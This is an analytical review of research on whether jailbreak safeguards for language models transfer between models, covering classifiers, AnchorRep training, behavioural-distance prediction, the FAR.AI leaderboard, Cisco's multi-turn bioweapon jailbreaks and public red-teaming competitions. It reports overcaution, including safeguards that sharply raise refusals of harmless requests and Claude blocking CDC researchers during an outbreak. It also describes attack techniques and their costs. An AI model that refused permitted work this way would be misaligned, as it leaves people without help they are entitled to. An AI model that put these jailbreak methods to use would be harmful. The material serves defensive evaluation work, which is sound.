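The most direct test of independence would be to put the same filter in front of several models and attack each combination. Anthropic has published more about its filters than most developers have, but it has not published this test.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution (a different document from Anthropic's statement of values). For instance, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of each kind, which the researchers used to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its assessment as the protected model writes, so it can stop a reply partway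 through.

The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5% when used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with safety training, using prompts from people they had paid to attack an earlier version of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on the model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers therefore reduced the success rate more than the training did. But the attackers had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by making the question milder. This probably explains why the attacks rarely worked even on the version without safety training. The comparison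 also involves only one underlying model. Running the classifiers in front of the version without safety training would test more directly how much the model matters.

Cunningham and colleagues rely on this result when they compare four later systems, which protect three different models. They say in a footnote that they do not believe the change of model affects the comparison much, because the earlier work showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Their testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

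| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

Although two of the systems protected the same model, none protected more than one, so the table cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the filter. The counts are also so small that, if the first two systems were equally robust, the second would still do at least this well by comparison about one time in four. The results do show that Anthropic repeated its general method on several models and got strong protection each time. However, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on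 the market has perfectly robust defences, and expert testers outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks against the third system that worked across the questions.

The fourth system depends on the model by design. Its first stage is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the internal numbers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Because the model has to compute its internal numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computing, and the whole system needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the first system in the table. But the weights in the probe's sum would be meaningless on a model that stores information differently, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model.

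### A portable recipe without a portable result

Developers who train protection into a model's weights usually can't copy the changed weights into a different model, but they can publish the training recipe. A recipe that other developers can carry out on another model is portable, but its results transfer only if that model gets about the same protection with about the same drawbacks.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed specifically against attacks that carry over from other models. The method is based on the idea that such attacks work because models arrange harmful prompts in similar ways internally. It trains a small add-on to the protected model's weights so that the model arranges those prompts differently from a second, unchanged model, called the anchor.

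To measure how similar the arrangements are, the researchers make a table for each model showing how alike its internal states are for every pair of prompts. They centre the tables to get *K*₁ and *K*₂, then calculate the similarity as tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / √(tr(*K*₁²) · tr(*K*₂²)), where tr(*K*₁*K*₂) is the sum of the products of the tables' matching entries. A value of 1 means that the two models relate the prompts to one another in the same way, and 0 means that the arrangements have nothing in common.

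Training lowers this similarity and pushes harmful prompts towards a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average internal states when it refuses and when it complies. Other parts of the training objective keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. The method needs only 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

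The researchers tested AnchorRep against 2,000 GCG attacks developed on 20 models. They applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-3-medium and Qwen-1.5-14B, and to three smaller ones, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. With AnchorRep, at most 1.1% of the attacks succeeded on any of the five. This is limited evidence that the protection transfers between models, because four of them had rates of 6% or less without AnchorRep. Only Mistral, where the rate fell from about 36% to 1.1%, had much room to improve.

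Wertheizer and colleagues also retrained Llama-3 and Mistral with four older recipes. The table shows how often attacks from other models succeeded, and how often replies to harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts were gibberish.

| Recipe | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Llama-3-8B: gibberish | Mistral-7B: attacks | Mistral-7B: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2% | 0% | about 34% | 0% |
| Circuit breaker | 0% | 77.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
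| RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 0.4% |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| CRL | 0.1% | 28.4% | 1.8% | 33.6% |
| AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

RMU did almost nothing on Mistral, and although it seems to work on Llama-3, that model hardly needed it. RepBend kept both attack rates low but made one in ten of Mistral's replies unusable. With its default settings, CRL turned all of Mistral's replies into gibberish, so the researchers used the settings from the original CRL paper instead. All four recipes were portable in the sense that they ran on both models. The comparison may somewhat favor AnchorRep, because the researchers tuned it for each model and mostly used published settings for the others.

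Two results also give reason to doubt the explanation for AnchorRep's success. Among related models, pairs with more similar arrangements shared more attacks, but among models from different families the correlation was negative. And when the researchers removed the part of the training that pushes Mistral away from the anchor, the ASR was still zero. The refusal rate on harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, however, rose by 32.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the full recipe. In this experiment, the push away from the anchor mainly prevented needless refusals, and the rest of the training was enough to stop the attacks.

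The strength of that push has to be tuned for each model. The researchers chose 0.7 for Mistral and 2.0 for Llama-3. On Mistral, refusals of the same harmless prompts rose by 76.4 points at 0.18 and by 49.0 points at 1.4. A developer who copied the Llama-3 setting to Mistral would probably get a model that was safe but nearly useless. The researchers also chose the anchor separately for each model.

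Even the tuned versions had different side effects. On a second set of harmless prompts, refusals rose by 12.8 points for Vicuna and fell by 8 points for Mistral. The protected models also sometimes produced "hollow compliance", the researchers' term for a fluent answer with no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. A judge could easily count such an answer as harmful, so people checked the apparently successful attacks by hand.

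Protection was less consistent against attackers with full access to the protected model. The researchers ran five kinds of adaptive attack on each of the five models. AnchorRep lowered the attack success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. AutoDAN's success rate fell by 74 percentage points on Mistral but did not change on Qwen. TAP, which uses a language model to reword requests, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3, down from 50%. Attacks that directly changed the numbers representing the words in a prompt succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models.

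## Predicting which models a safeguard will work on

When a safeguard works well on some models and badly on others, a deployer with an untested model needs to know which results apply to it. Results from the same developer's other models can be badly misleading. The prompt that Liu and colleagues developed on one OpenAI model worked very well on a Google model but badly on another OpenAI model.

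Helm and colleagues measured how differently 82 models from 24 developers answer the same prompts, then tested whether a safeguard chosen on one model works better on models that behave like it. They describe this as the first study of how safeguard transfer depends on behavioural distance. It covers one kind of safeguard, an example of a refusal placed before the user's prompt. They found that a few dozen prompts are enough to predict roughly how vulnerable a new model is. Predicting which safeguard will suit the model is much harder, and their method did only slightly better than using a safeguard chosen on a random source model.

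### Measuring how differently two models behave

The researchers sent the same 2,622 prompts, called probes, to every model. All but 254 were harmful requests. An embedding model then converted each answer into a list of numbers, such that answers with similar content have similar lists. If a model answers a probe several times, the method averages the lists, but in the main experiment each model answered each probe once.

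The distance between models *i* and *k* is

*D* = √( (1/*m*) · Σⱼ ‖*μ*ᵢⱼ − *μ*ₖⱼ‖² )

where *m* is the number of probes, *μ*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s averaged list for probe *j*, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between two lists. If two models' answers are 0.1 apart on one probe and 0.7 apart on another, the distance is √((0.01 + 0.49)/2) = 0.5.

Finally, multidimensional scaling gives each model a position in a space with only a few dimensions, so that the distances between models are as close to *D* as possible. It is like drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proved that under suitable conditions these positions converge as the amount of data grows. The method requires only the models' answers, whereas the similarity measure that Angell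 and colleagues used to predict attack transfer requires the models' internal states.

### Vulnerability from a few probes

Helm and colleagues used the 79 models with complete data to test whether a model's position predicts its ASR. They repeatedly split these models at random into 50 with known ASRs and 29 whose ASRs they predicted using 1 to 100 probes.

The simplest prediction is the share of those probes that succeed. With five probes and a true ASR of 50%, its standard error is about 22 percentage points, so it is nearly useless. The other prediction uses the new model's position and the known models' ASRs. The researchers also combined the two, giving the new model's own probe results an average weight of 17% with one probe and 84% with 50.

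With five probes, the combined prediction was on average 5.2 points closer to the true ASR than the simple count. The advantage fell to 2.4 points with ten probes and 0.3 with 50. The other models' answers are therefore useful when a tester can run only a few probes, but a tester with 50 could use the simple count alone.

The researchers also tried to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the models. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50 probes, 98% fewer than the full set.

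Probes from the harmless category predicted ASR about as well as those from a typical harmful category, so Helm and colleagues suggest that a tester may not need to send harmful requests at all. But these harmless probes were worded like harmful ones, so a model's answers to them partly reflect how readily it refuses. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests of this kind, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude. Harmless questions that don't resemble harmful ones, such as questions about cooking, might predict ASR much less well.

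That study also gives independent support for short safety tests. Item response theory, developed for school and aptitude exams, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker candidates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten prompts, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, ranked the models in almost the same order as the full benchmark (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). With 50 prompts, random selection predicted the score at least as well as this method on five of the eight benchmarks.

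*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on six benchmarks. Where short tests could closely reproduce the full ranking, they did so with at least 80% fewer answers. Many prompts are of little use for comparing models because nearly every model handles them safely. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time.

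Helm and colleagues compared their method with a simple version of item response theory, which predicted better than the models' positions alone with ten or more probes. Combining all three predictions worked best, with an average error of 10.8 points with five probes, compared with 12.5 for item response theory alone.

All these methods predict how a model would score on a longer test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that reproducing a benchmark with fewer prompts does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. If the full test uses old attacks or a poor judge, the short version will reproduce its mistakes.

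### Borrowing a safeguard from the nearest model

Each safeguard in the transfer experiment is one example of an attack and a refusal, which the deployer puts in front of the user's prompt. The hope is that the model will follow the example and refuse the next attack too. For each source model, the researchers tried 220 such examples and chose the one that left the lowest ASR. They then measured its effect on a target model as

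Δ = (target's ASR without a safeguard) − (target's ASR with the source's chosen example)

The nearest-neighbour rule uses the example chosen on the source model closest to the target. In this invented case, the target's ASR is 60% without a safeguard.

| Invented figures | Distance from target | Chosen example | Target's ASR with it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A, from another developer | 0.2 | Example 1 | 35% | 25 points |
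| Source B, from the target's developer | 0.5 | Example 2 | 45% | 15 points |

The rule selects Example 1, which is 10 points better than going by developer.

The 220 examples, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm, were real refusals by five models with low attack success rates. The researchers used 23 source models, 13 selected to represent the whole population and 10 selected at random. They tested every example on every source model with 99 attacks, then tested each source model's chosen example on 30 randomly selected targets with 550 attacks. Their analysis covers the 51 targets that received examples from at least three sources.

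The table shows how many more points the ASR fell when the example came from the nearest source than when it came from another source. The language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, classified each reply by whether it gave substantive help.

| Nearest source compared with | Targets | Phrase matching | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source from the same developer | 30 | 4.1 points (p = 0.004) | 0.9 points (p = 0.04) |
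| A random source | 51 | 3.8 points (p < 0.001) | 1.4 points (p < 0.001) |

These gains are small compared with the safeguard's total effect. The ASR fell by 32.7 points with the nearest source's example and 28.6 points with one from the same developer, as measured by phrase matching. The falls were 22.1 and 21.2 points according to the language-model judge.

Knowing the developer did not help. Phrase matching showed no detectable difference between examples selected on a model from the same developer, examples selected on a random model, and random examples that nobody had selected for effectiveness. The lack of improvement over unselected examples is surprising, because it means that testing 220 examples on an arbitrary model had no detectable benefit for the target. Scoring by the language-model judge did show a modest benefit.

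The average gain over same-developer sources came from a minority of targets. The nearest source did better on 14 of the 30 targets, by an average of 9.8 points, did worse on eight, by an average of 1.7, and tied on the other eight. Choosing the nearest source therefore seems to help substantially on some targets and rarely do much harm. A split at least as favourable as 14 to 8 would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the case for the rule depends more on the size of its gains than on how often they occur.

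A deployer may not need many source models either. On the 15 targets that received every source's example, three representative source models gave 93% of the benefit of all 23 as measured by phrase matching, and 99% as measured by the language-model judge. Helm and colleagues found that the models fall most naturally into three groups by behaviour, but the groups are not very distinct and one contains 67 of the 82 models. Three sources may therefore be enough mainly because most models behave alike.

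### Good matches or just good examples

Helm and colleagues' main evidence that distance matters is that safeguards reduce ASR less, on average, as the distance between source and target grows. They sorted the results into ten groups by distance and found a rank correlation of −0.88 between distance and the average fall in ASR (−0.82 with the language-model judge). A correlation of −1 would mean that the effect was smaller in each more distant group.

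Averaging within groups hides the differences between individual models. If the average effect fell steadily from 30 points in the nearest group to 25 in the farthest, the correlation would be −1 even if individual results varied by 20 points in either direction. The correlation of −0.88 therefore describes a consistent trend across groups, but a deployer can't use it to judge how reliable the prediction is for one model.

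The correlation also depends on how the researchers measured distance. The −0.88 comes from the full distances, *D*, which gave a gain of 2.6 points over same-developer sources. The 4.1-point gain comes from positions in two dimensions, which the researchers selected by cross-validation. With those positions, the correlation is only −0.44 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Across the seven versions they tried, the gain ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 points by phrase matching and from 0.4 to 1.5 by the language-model judge.

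Part of the trend may come from differences in how vulnerable the models were initially. The smallest group contains three models that are far from most of the others and have unusually low ASRs, which leave little room for improvement. Comparing two sources on the same target avoids this problem because the starting rate is the same.

A very safe *source* model causes a different problem for those comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the 23 sources, but none of the probes succeeded against it even without a safeguard. Nearly all 220 examples must therefore have tied, so its "best" example was close to an arbitrary choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the only Anthropic source, so the same-developer comparison had to use that example for any other Anthropic model. Part of the benefit of choosing the nearest source may come from usually avoiding sources like this, rather than from matching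 similar models.

The strongest reason to doubt that matching is necessary is that one good example worked just as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. The 23 sources chose 17 different examples. On the 15 targets that received all 17, the single best example lowered the ASR by an average of 28.2 points when measured by phrase matching, compared with 27.6 for the nearest-neighbour rule. When measured by the language-model judge, both lowered it by 15.0 points. Helm and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits performance more than the choice of source model.

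This comparison is a little unfair to the rule, because the researchers picked the best example after seeing the results on those targets, while a deployer would have to choose it in advance. A fairer test would select the example with the lowest average ASR across all the source models and give it to every target. If that matched the nearest-neighbour rule, deployers could use one example everywhere and wouldn't need to measure distance.

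A deployer with only one model could also test this kind of safeguard directly instead of predicting whether it will work. Testing 220 examples with 99 attacks takes 21,780 requests. The whole transfer experiment used about 1.5 million requests and cost about $1,000, so at the same average price the deployer would pay about $15. Some models cost much more per request, and the researchers excluded eight from the pool of possible sources for that reason. Borrowing results makes more sense for an organisation with hundreds of configurations, or for safeguards that are expensive to test.

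### Refusing harmless requests too

The examples also made the models answer far fewer harmless requests. With its own chosen example in place, the average source model went from answering 73% of 100 harmless probes to 41% as measured by phrase matching, and from 68% to 47% as measured by the language-model judge. On attacks not used to choose the examples, ASR fell by about as much as the share of harmless requests answered, although the researchers could check this on only 11 models.

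So the experiment may mostly show how well a general reluctance to answer transfers between models. The researchers selected examples only for their effect on ASR, which favours any example that makes a model refuse everything. The nearest-neighbour rule did not reduce unnecessary refusals, which were about equally common however the researchers chose the source. In-context safeguards need not reduce usefulness this much. Zhang and colleagues found that they usually balanced safety and usefulness better than rule-based safeguards.

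The results also depend on the judge. On the same sample of answers, the average ASR was 51.3% with phrase matching and 22.6% with the language-model judge. The models ranked similarly under both judges, which is reassuring for predicting vulnerability. But the benefit of choosing the nearest source over one from the same developer was more than four times as large with phrase matching as with the language-model judge.

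Phrase matching may exaggerate that benefit because the researchers also used it to choose the examples. An example that teaches a model to repeat a standard refusal phrase will score well under this rule, even if the model then helps. The language-model judge is a useful check, but not a definitive one. When Nguyen and colleagues scored a fiction-based attack with two AI judges, one counted no successes in 150 attempts and the other counted 56.

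The attacks were also easier to run than realistic ones. The researchers took them from *MultiBreak*, a collection of conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, but sent only the last turn of each. They did not adapt the attacks to the safeguard either, so the experiment does not show whether behavioural distance would still matter against adaptive attacks.

### One model with 100 system prompts

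Helm and colleagues repeated the study on one model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, with 100 system prompts. Another model wrote the prompts to resemble those of real products, with instructions about things like tone, role and safety. The ASR ranged from 22% to 80% across these prompts, so a deployer could learn very little about a particular product from an ASR published for the model alone.

Vulnerability was again fairly predictable. The combined method's score for picking out the most vulnerable quarter was 0.62 with five probes, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. A company with many chatbots built on one model could use a short test like this to decide which to examine first.

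Choosing a safeguard by distance helped even less than across different models. The nearest source configuration beat a random one by 1.0 percentage point (p = 0.007). Ten of the 21 source configurations shared the same chosen example, so the choice of source often made no difference.

Examples borrowed from other configurations beat random examples on 91% of targets. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 99 attacks to choose the examples and to test them on the targets, so some examples would have done better partly because they happened to suit those attacks. In the main experiment, only 30 of the 99 selection attacks were also in the transfer test, and leaving out those 30 did not change the conclusions.

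### Later work

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have tested whether behavioural distance predicts safeguard transfer. The 82 models include some from late 2025 and early 2026, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5, but many are older and none is among the strongest models now available.

The researchers' related work has focused on predicting scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) showed in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* that stored answers from earlier models can reduce the number of questions needed to evaluate a new one. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that every model answer the same questions. Their method compares answers to similar questions and gives more weight to pairs of questions that are closer in meaning.

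They tested it on 93 models and 18 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, translation and law. With one question per task, the average error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for simply scoring the model's answer. With eight questions per task, simple scoring had a slightly lower error (0.092 against 0.109), and combining several methods lowered it further (0.073). This makes the approach more practical, because organisations rarely use identical tests, but the study did not involve safeguards.

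*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests safeguard transfer for AI agents that use add-on packages of instructions called skills. The researchers developed one version of a safeguard on GLM-5 and another on Kimi-K2.6, then applied both versions unchanged to other models. Both lowered the attack success rate on the other models, but the remaining rate and the agents' performance on ordinary tasks varied by model. The researchers did not measure behavioural distance, so the results do not show whether the models most like GLM-5 benefited most from the version developed on it.

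## Tests of deployed systems from different developers

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the safeguard and could also run the model without it. People who test a commercial product can do neither. The developer may combine trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, and can change any of them without notice. A test therefore shows how the whole system behaved at the time and cannot isolate the effect of one safeguard.

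Suppose 1% of attacks succeed on a product. The developer might have a single filter that stops 99% of them, or a model that refuses 90% and a filter that stops 90% of the rest. If another company put the same filter in front of a model that never refuses, about 1% of attacks would succeed in the first case and 10% in the second. The developer can tell which case applies by switching the filter off, but an outside tester can't.

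### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI through each developer's programming interface (API). They built the attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, for instance inside a role-play, while others add a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question. The researchers drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

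They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it for that area if it failed on more than half. They repeated this with 24 other requests, and ran an attack on all 72 requests in an area only if it passed both rounds there.

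| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These counts imply a minimum level of attack transfer between developers. All four systems faced the same 500 expert-chosen attacks, of which 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two counts add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both. This means at least half of the attacks that were universal on Gemini were also universal on Grok, though perhaps in a different threat area. None of them were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Transfer was also uneven in 2023, when suffixes developed on Vicuna often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever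 on Claude.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain the gap. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply had to pass all three to count as a success. The researchers then labelled 600 replies by hand. The judge had missed 23.0% of the real successes on Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5, and 24.7% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was about equally strict with both. The final labels for 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successes, so the judge's miss rate on those models can't be estimated. But the labels are direct human evidence that successes were rare with these two models.

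The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in the cyber area. An attack that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. Passing was still possible, since ten expert-chosen attacks did so on Grok 4.3. But the lack of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than the same result would be in the cyber area. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but the full report supports this for only four of the five areas, with biology the exception.

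All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance, including the follow-up questions, which did not depend on the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but acknowledged that these can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The two zeros in the table therefore measure resistance only to attacks that nobody had tailored to those products.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

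The costs in the table for Grok and Gemini are simple averages, the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variants of the same idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it is reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

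The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, keeps it if at least half succeed, and tests the remaining candidates on another 95 requests, for 103 in all. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first step, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 875 attempts for 50 candidates, which costs about $44. Without the first step, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost about $258. The full formula raises the estimate if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because a search is less likely to find a single cluster of similar attacks than to find any one of several scattered attacks.

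By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the threat area. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either system. FAR.AI's statement that both systems broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the simple averages. The choice of measure also changes which area looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second measure. The order of the systems, however, stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

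For the two systems that held, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations are. This is reassuring if the attacker picks combinations at random, but there are more than 100 million of them, so 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks, and someone who knows where to look might find one for much less. The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and they count only API charges, which leaves out further costs if the developer closes the attacker's account halfway through.

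### A standard based on other developers' safeguards

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. To address this, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A system meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says a system can meet the standard and still be insecure.

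The standard is a list of attacks to withstand, so a developer that installs every recommended safeguard and still fails the attacks has not met it. Defining the standard this way makes sense because safeguards transfer so unevenly. FAR.AI's launch statement describes the standard as "built entirely from defenses that peer developers have already deployed", but the safeguards are separate recommendations. Timm and colleagues advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and internal state, filter inputs and outputs independently, train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of attacks.

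FAR.AI is also confident that the recommended safeguards would work for every other developer, saying they have "a proven path to the same level of protection". The evidence is that two companies have taken roughly that path. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI deployed several layers of safeguards with ChatGPT Agent two months later, and both companies' 2026 models withstood the attacks. This is reasonable evidence that the general approach can work for more than one developer, but I would not call the path proven, because nobody took a weak system, added the recommended safeguards and attacked it again.

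Such a test would also need to establish which safeguards the weak systems, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already run, since a tester can't see this from outside. If either developer already uses input and output filters of the recommended kind, the leaderboard shows that these filters can fail as well as succeed, and the difference lies in how well each company built them. If neither does, the case for adopting them is much stronger.

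Davies, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, and reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. This is a reason to doubt that the two systems held simply because better models are harder to fool. Davies attributes the progress to investment, which fits FAR.AI's view that developers can choose to close the gap. But Timm and colleagues also think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that starts now may not get the same protection just by installing the same kinds of filter.

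The hospital from the opening example should also be careful about what it infers from the leaderboard. Timm and colleagues argue that a system with weak safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks is probably weak elsewhere too, since developers have put the most effort into those areas. But strong safeguards in those areas don't imply strong safeguards elsewhere. A company could have excellent filters for nerve agents and still handle conversations about self-harm badly, and the hospital's patients are much more likely to bring up self-harm.

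### Why Cisco broke systems that FAR.AI did not

In the same month, the network equipment company Cisco appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the test. Cisco's researchers gradually steered conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around the models' restrictions and got information about biological weapons within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%.

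Both results can be right. A tester who steers a conversation can react to each reply, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not do. FAR.AI also used a much stricter standard, since an attack had to produce specific and usable help on three quarters of a long list of requests, whereas other tests can count a single conversation as a success. "Information about biological weapons" covers everything from the history of anthrax to a laboratory protocol, so one can't compare Cisco's 88% with any number on the leaderboard without knowing which answers Cisco counted. Still, Cisco's result is a good reason not to read FAR.AI's zeros as proof that nobody can get past the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT.

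Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. This kind of failure would not affect the leaderboard, which ranks systems only by how well they withstand attacks.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. The index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

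For its index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters the developers run there, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. A gap between a closed system and an open one may therefore come from the model, the filters or both, which is a problem for anyone using the index to study transfer. Testing open-weight models without filters is realistic for a motivated attacker, who can download a model and leave the filters off. It is less useful to a deployer who plans to put a guard model in front of an open-weight model, since nobody has tested that combination.

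### Public competitions

Competitions include the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. Gray Swan, an AI security company, pays members of the public to break models without telling them which model they are attacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the latest, held in November 2026, about a quarter of the 4,508 participants broke a model at least once, and 157,308 of the 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) succeeded.

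The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about six attempts for an even chance of breaking Nemotron and about 230 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Even 230 attempts would not stop a determined person. Real attempts are not independent, because skilled participants learn from their failures and repeat what works.

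These rates do not measure how often an attack that succeeded against one developer's model also worked on another's. Two models could each have a break rate of 3% because the same prompts broke both, or because entirely different prompts broke each one. Gray Swan would have to replay each successful prompt on every other model and publish the results by pair of developers to distinguish these cases. It already uses attacks from the competitions in its own benchmarks, so a new model's score there probably depends partly on whether attacks invented against older models still work.

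The benchmarks also cover newer systems than FAR.AI's July report, and all four developers in that report have since released newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%, and the chance for biological weapons at 2.9%. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%, so OpenAI is still ahead of Google on this kind of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero in July, but that test looked for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to achieve than a single break. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher figures therefore do not mean that OpenAI's safeguards have become worse.

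### When a developer replaces its model

A deployer that stays with one developer still has to move to new models, so it matters whether safeguard results carry over between versions. Developers usually describe their safeguards by comparing a new model with the previous one. FAR.AI points out in its launch statement that this comparison can show improvement without establishing whether the system is secure. The comparison can also hide a mixed result if the developer reports only an overall score.

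Grok's results were mixed. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on Grok 4.5. Among the expert-chosen attacks, the number of universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten to zero. In the other four threat areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more overall. SpaceXAI may have added a safeguard specific to biology, which would explain why only biology improved, but the test can't confirm this. A deployer who heard only that the new model was safer on biology would get the wrong idea about the other areas, and one who heard only that it had more jailbreaks would get the wrong idea about biology.

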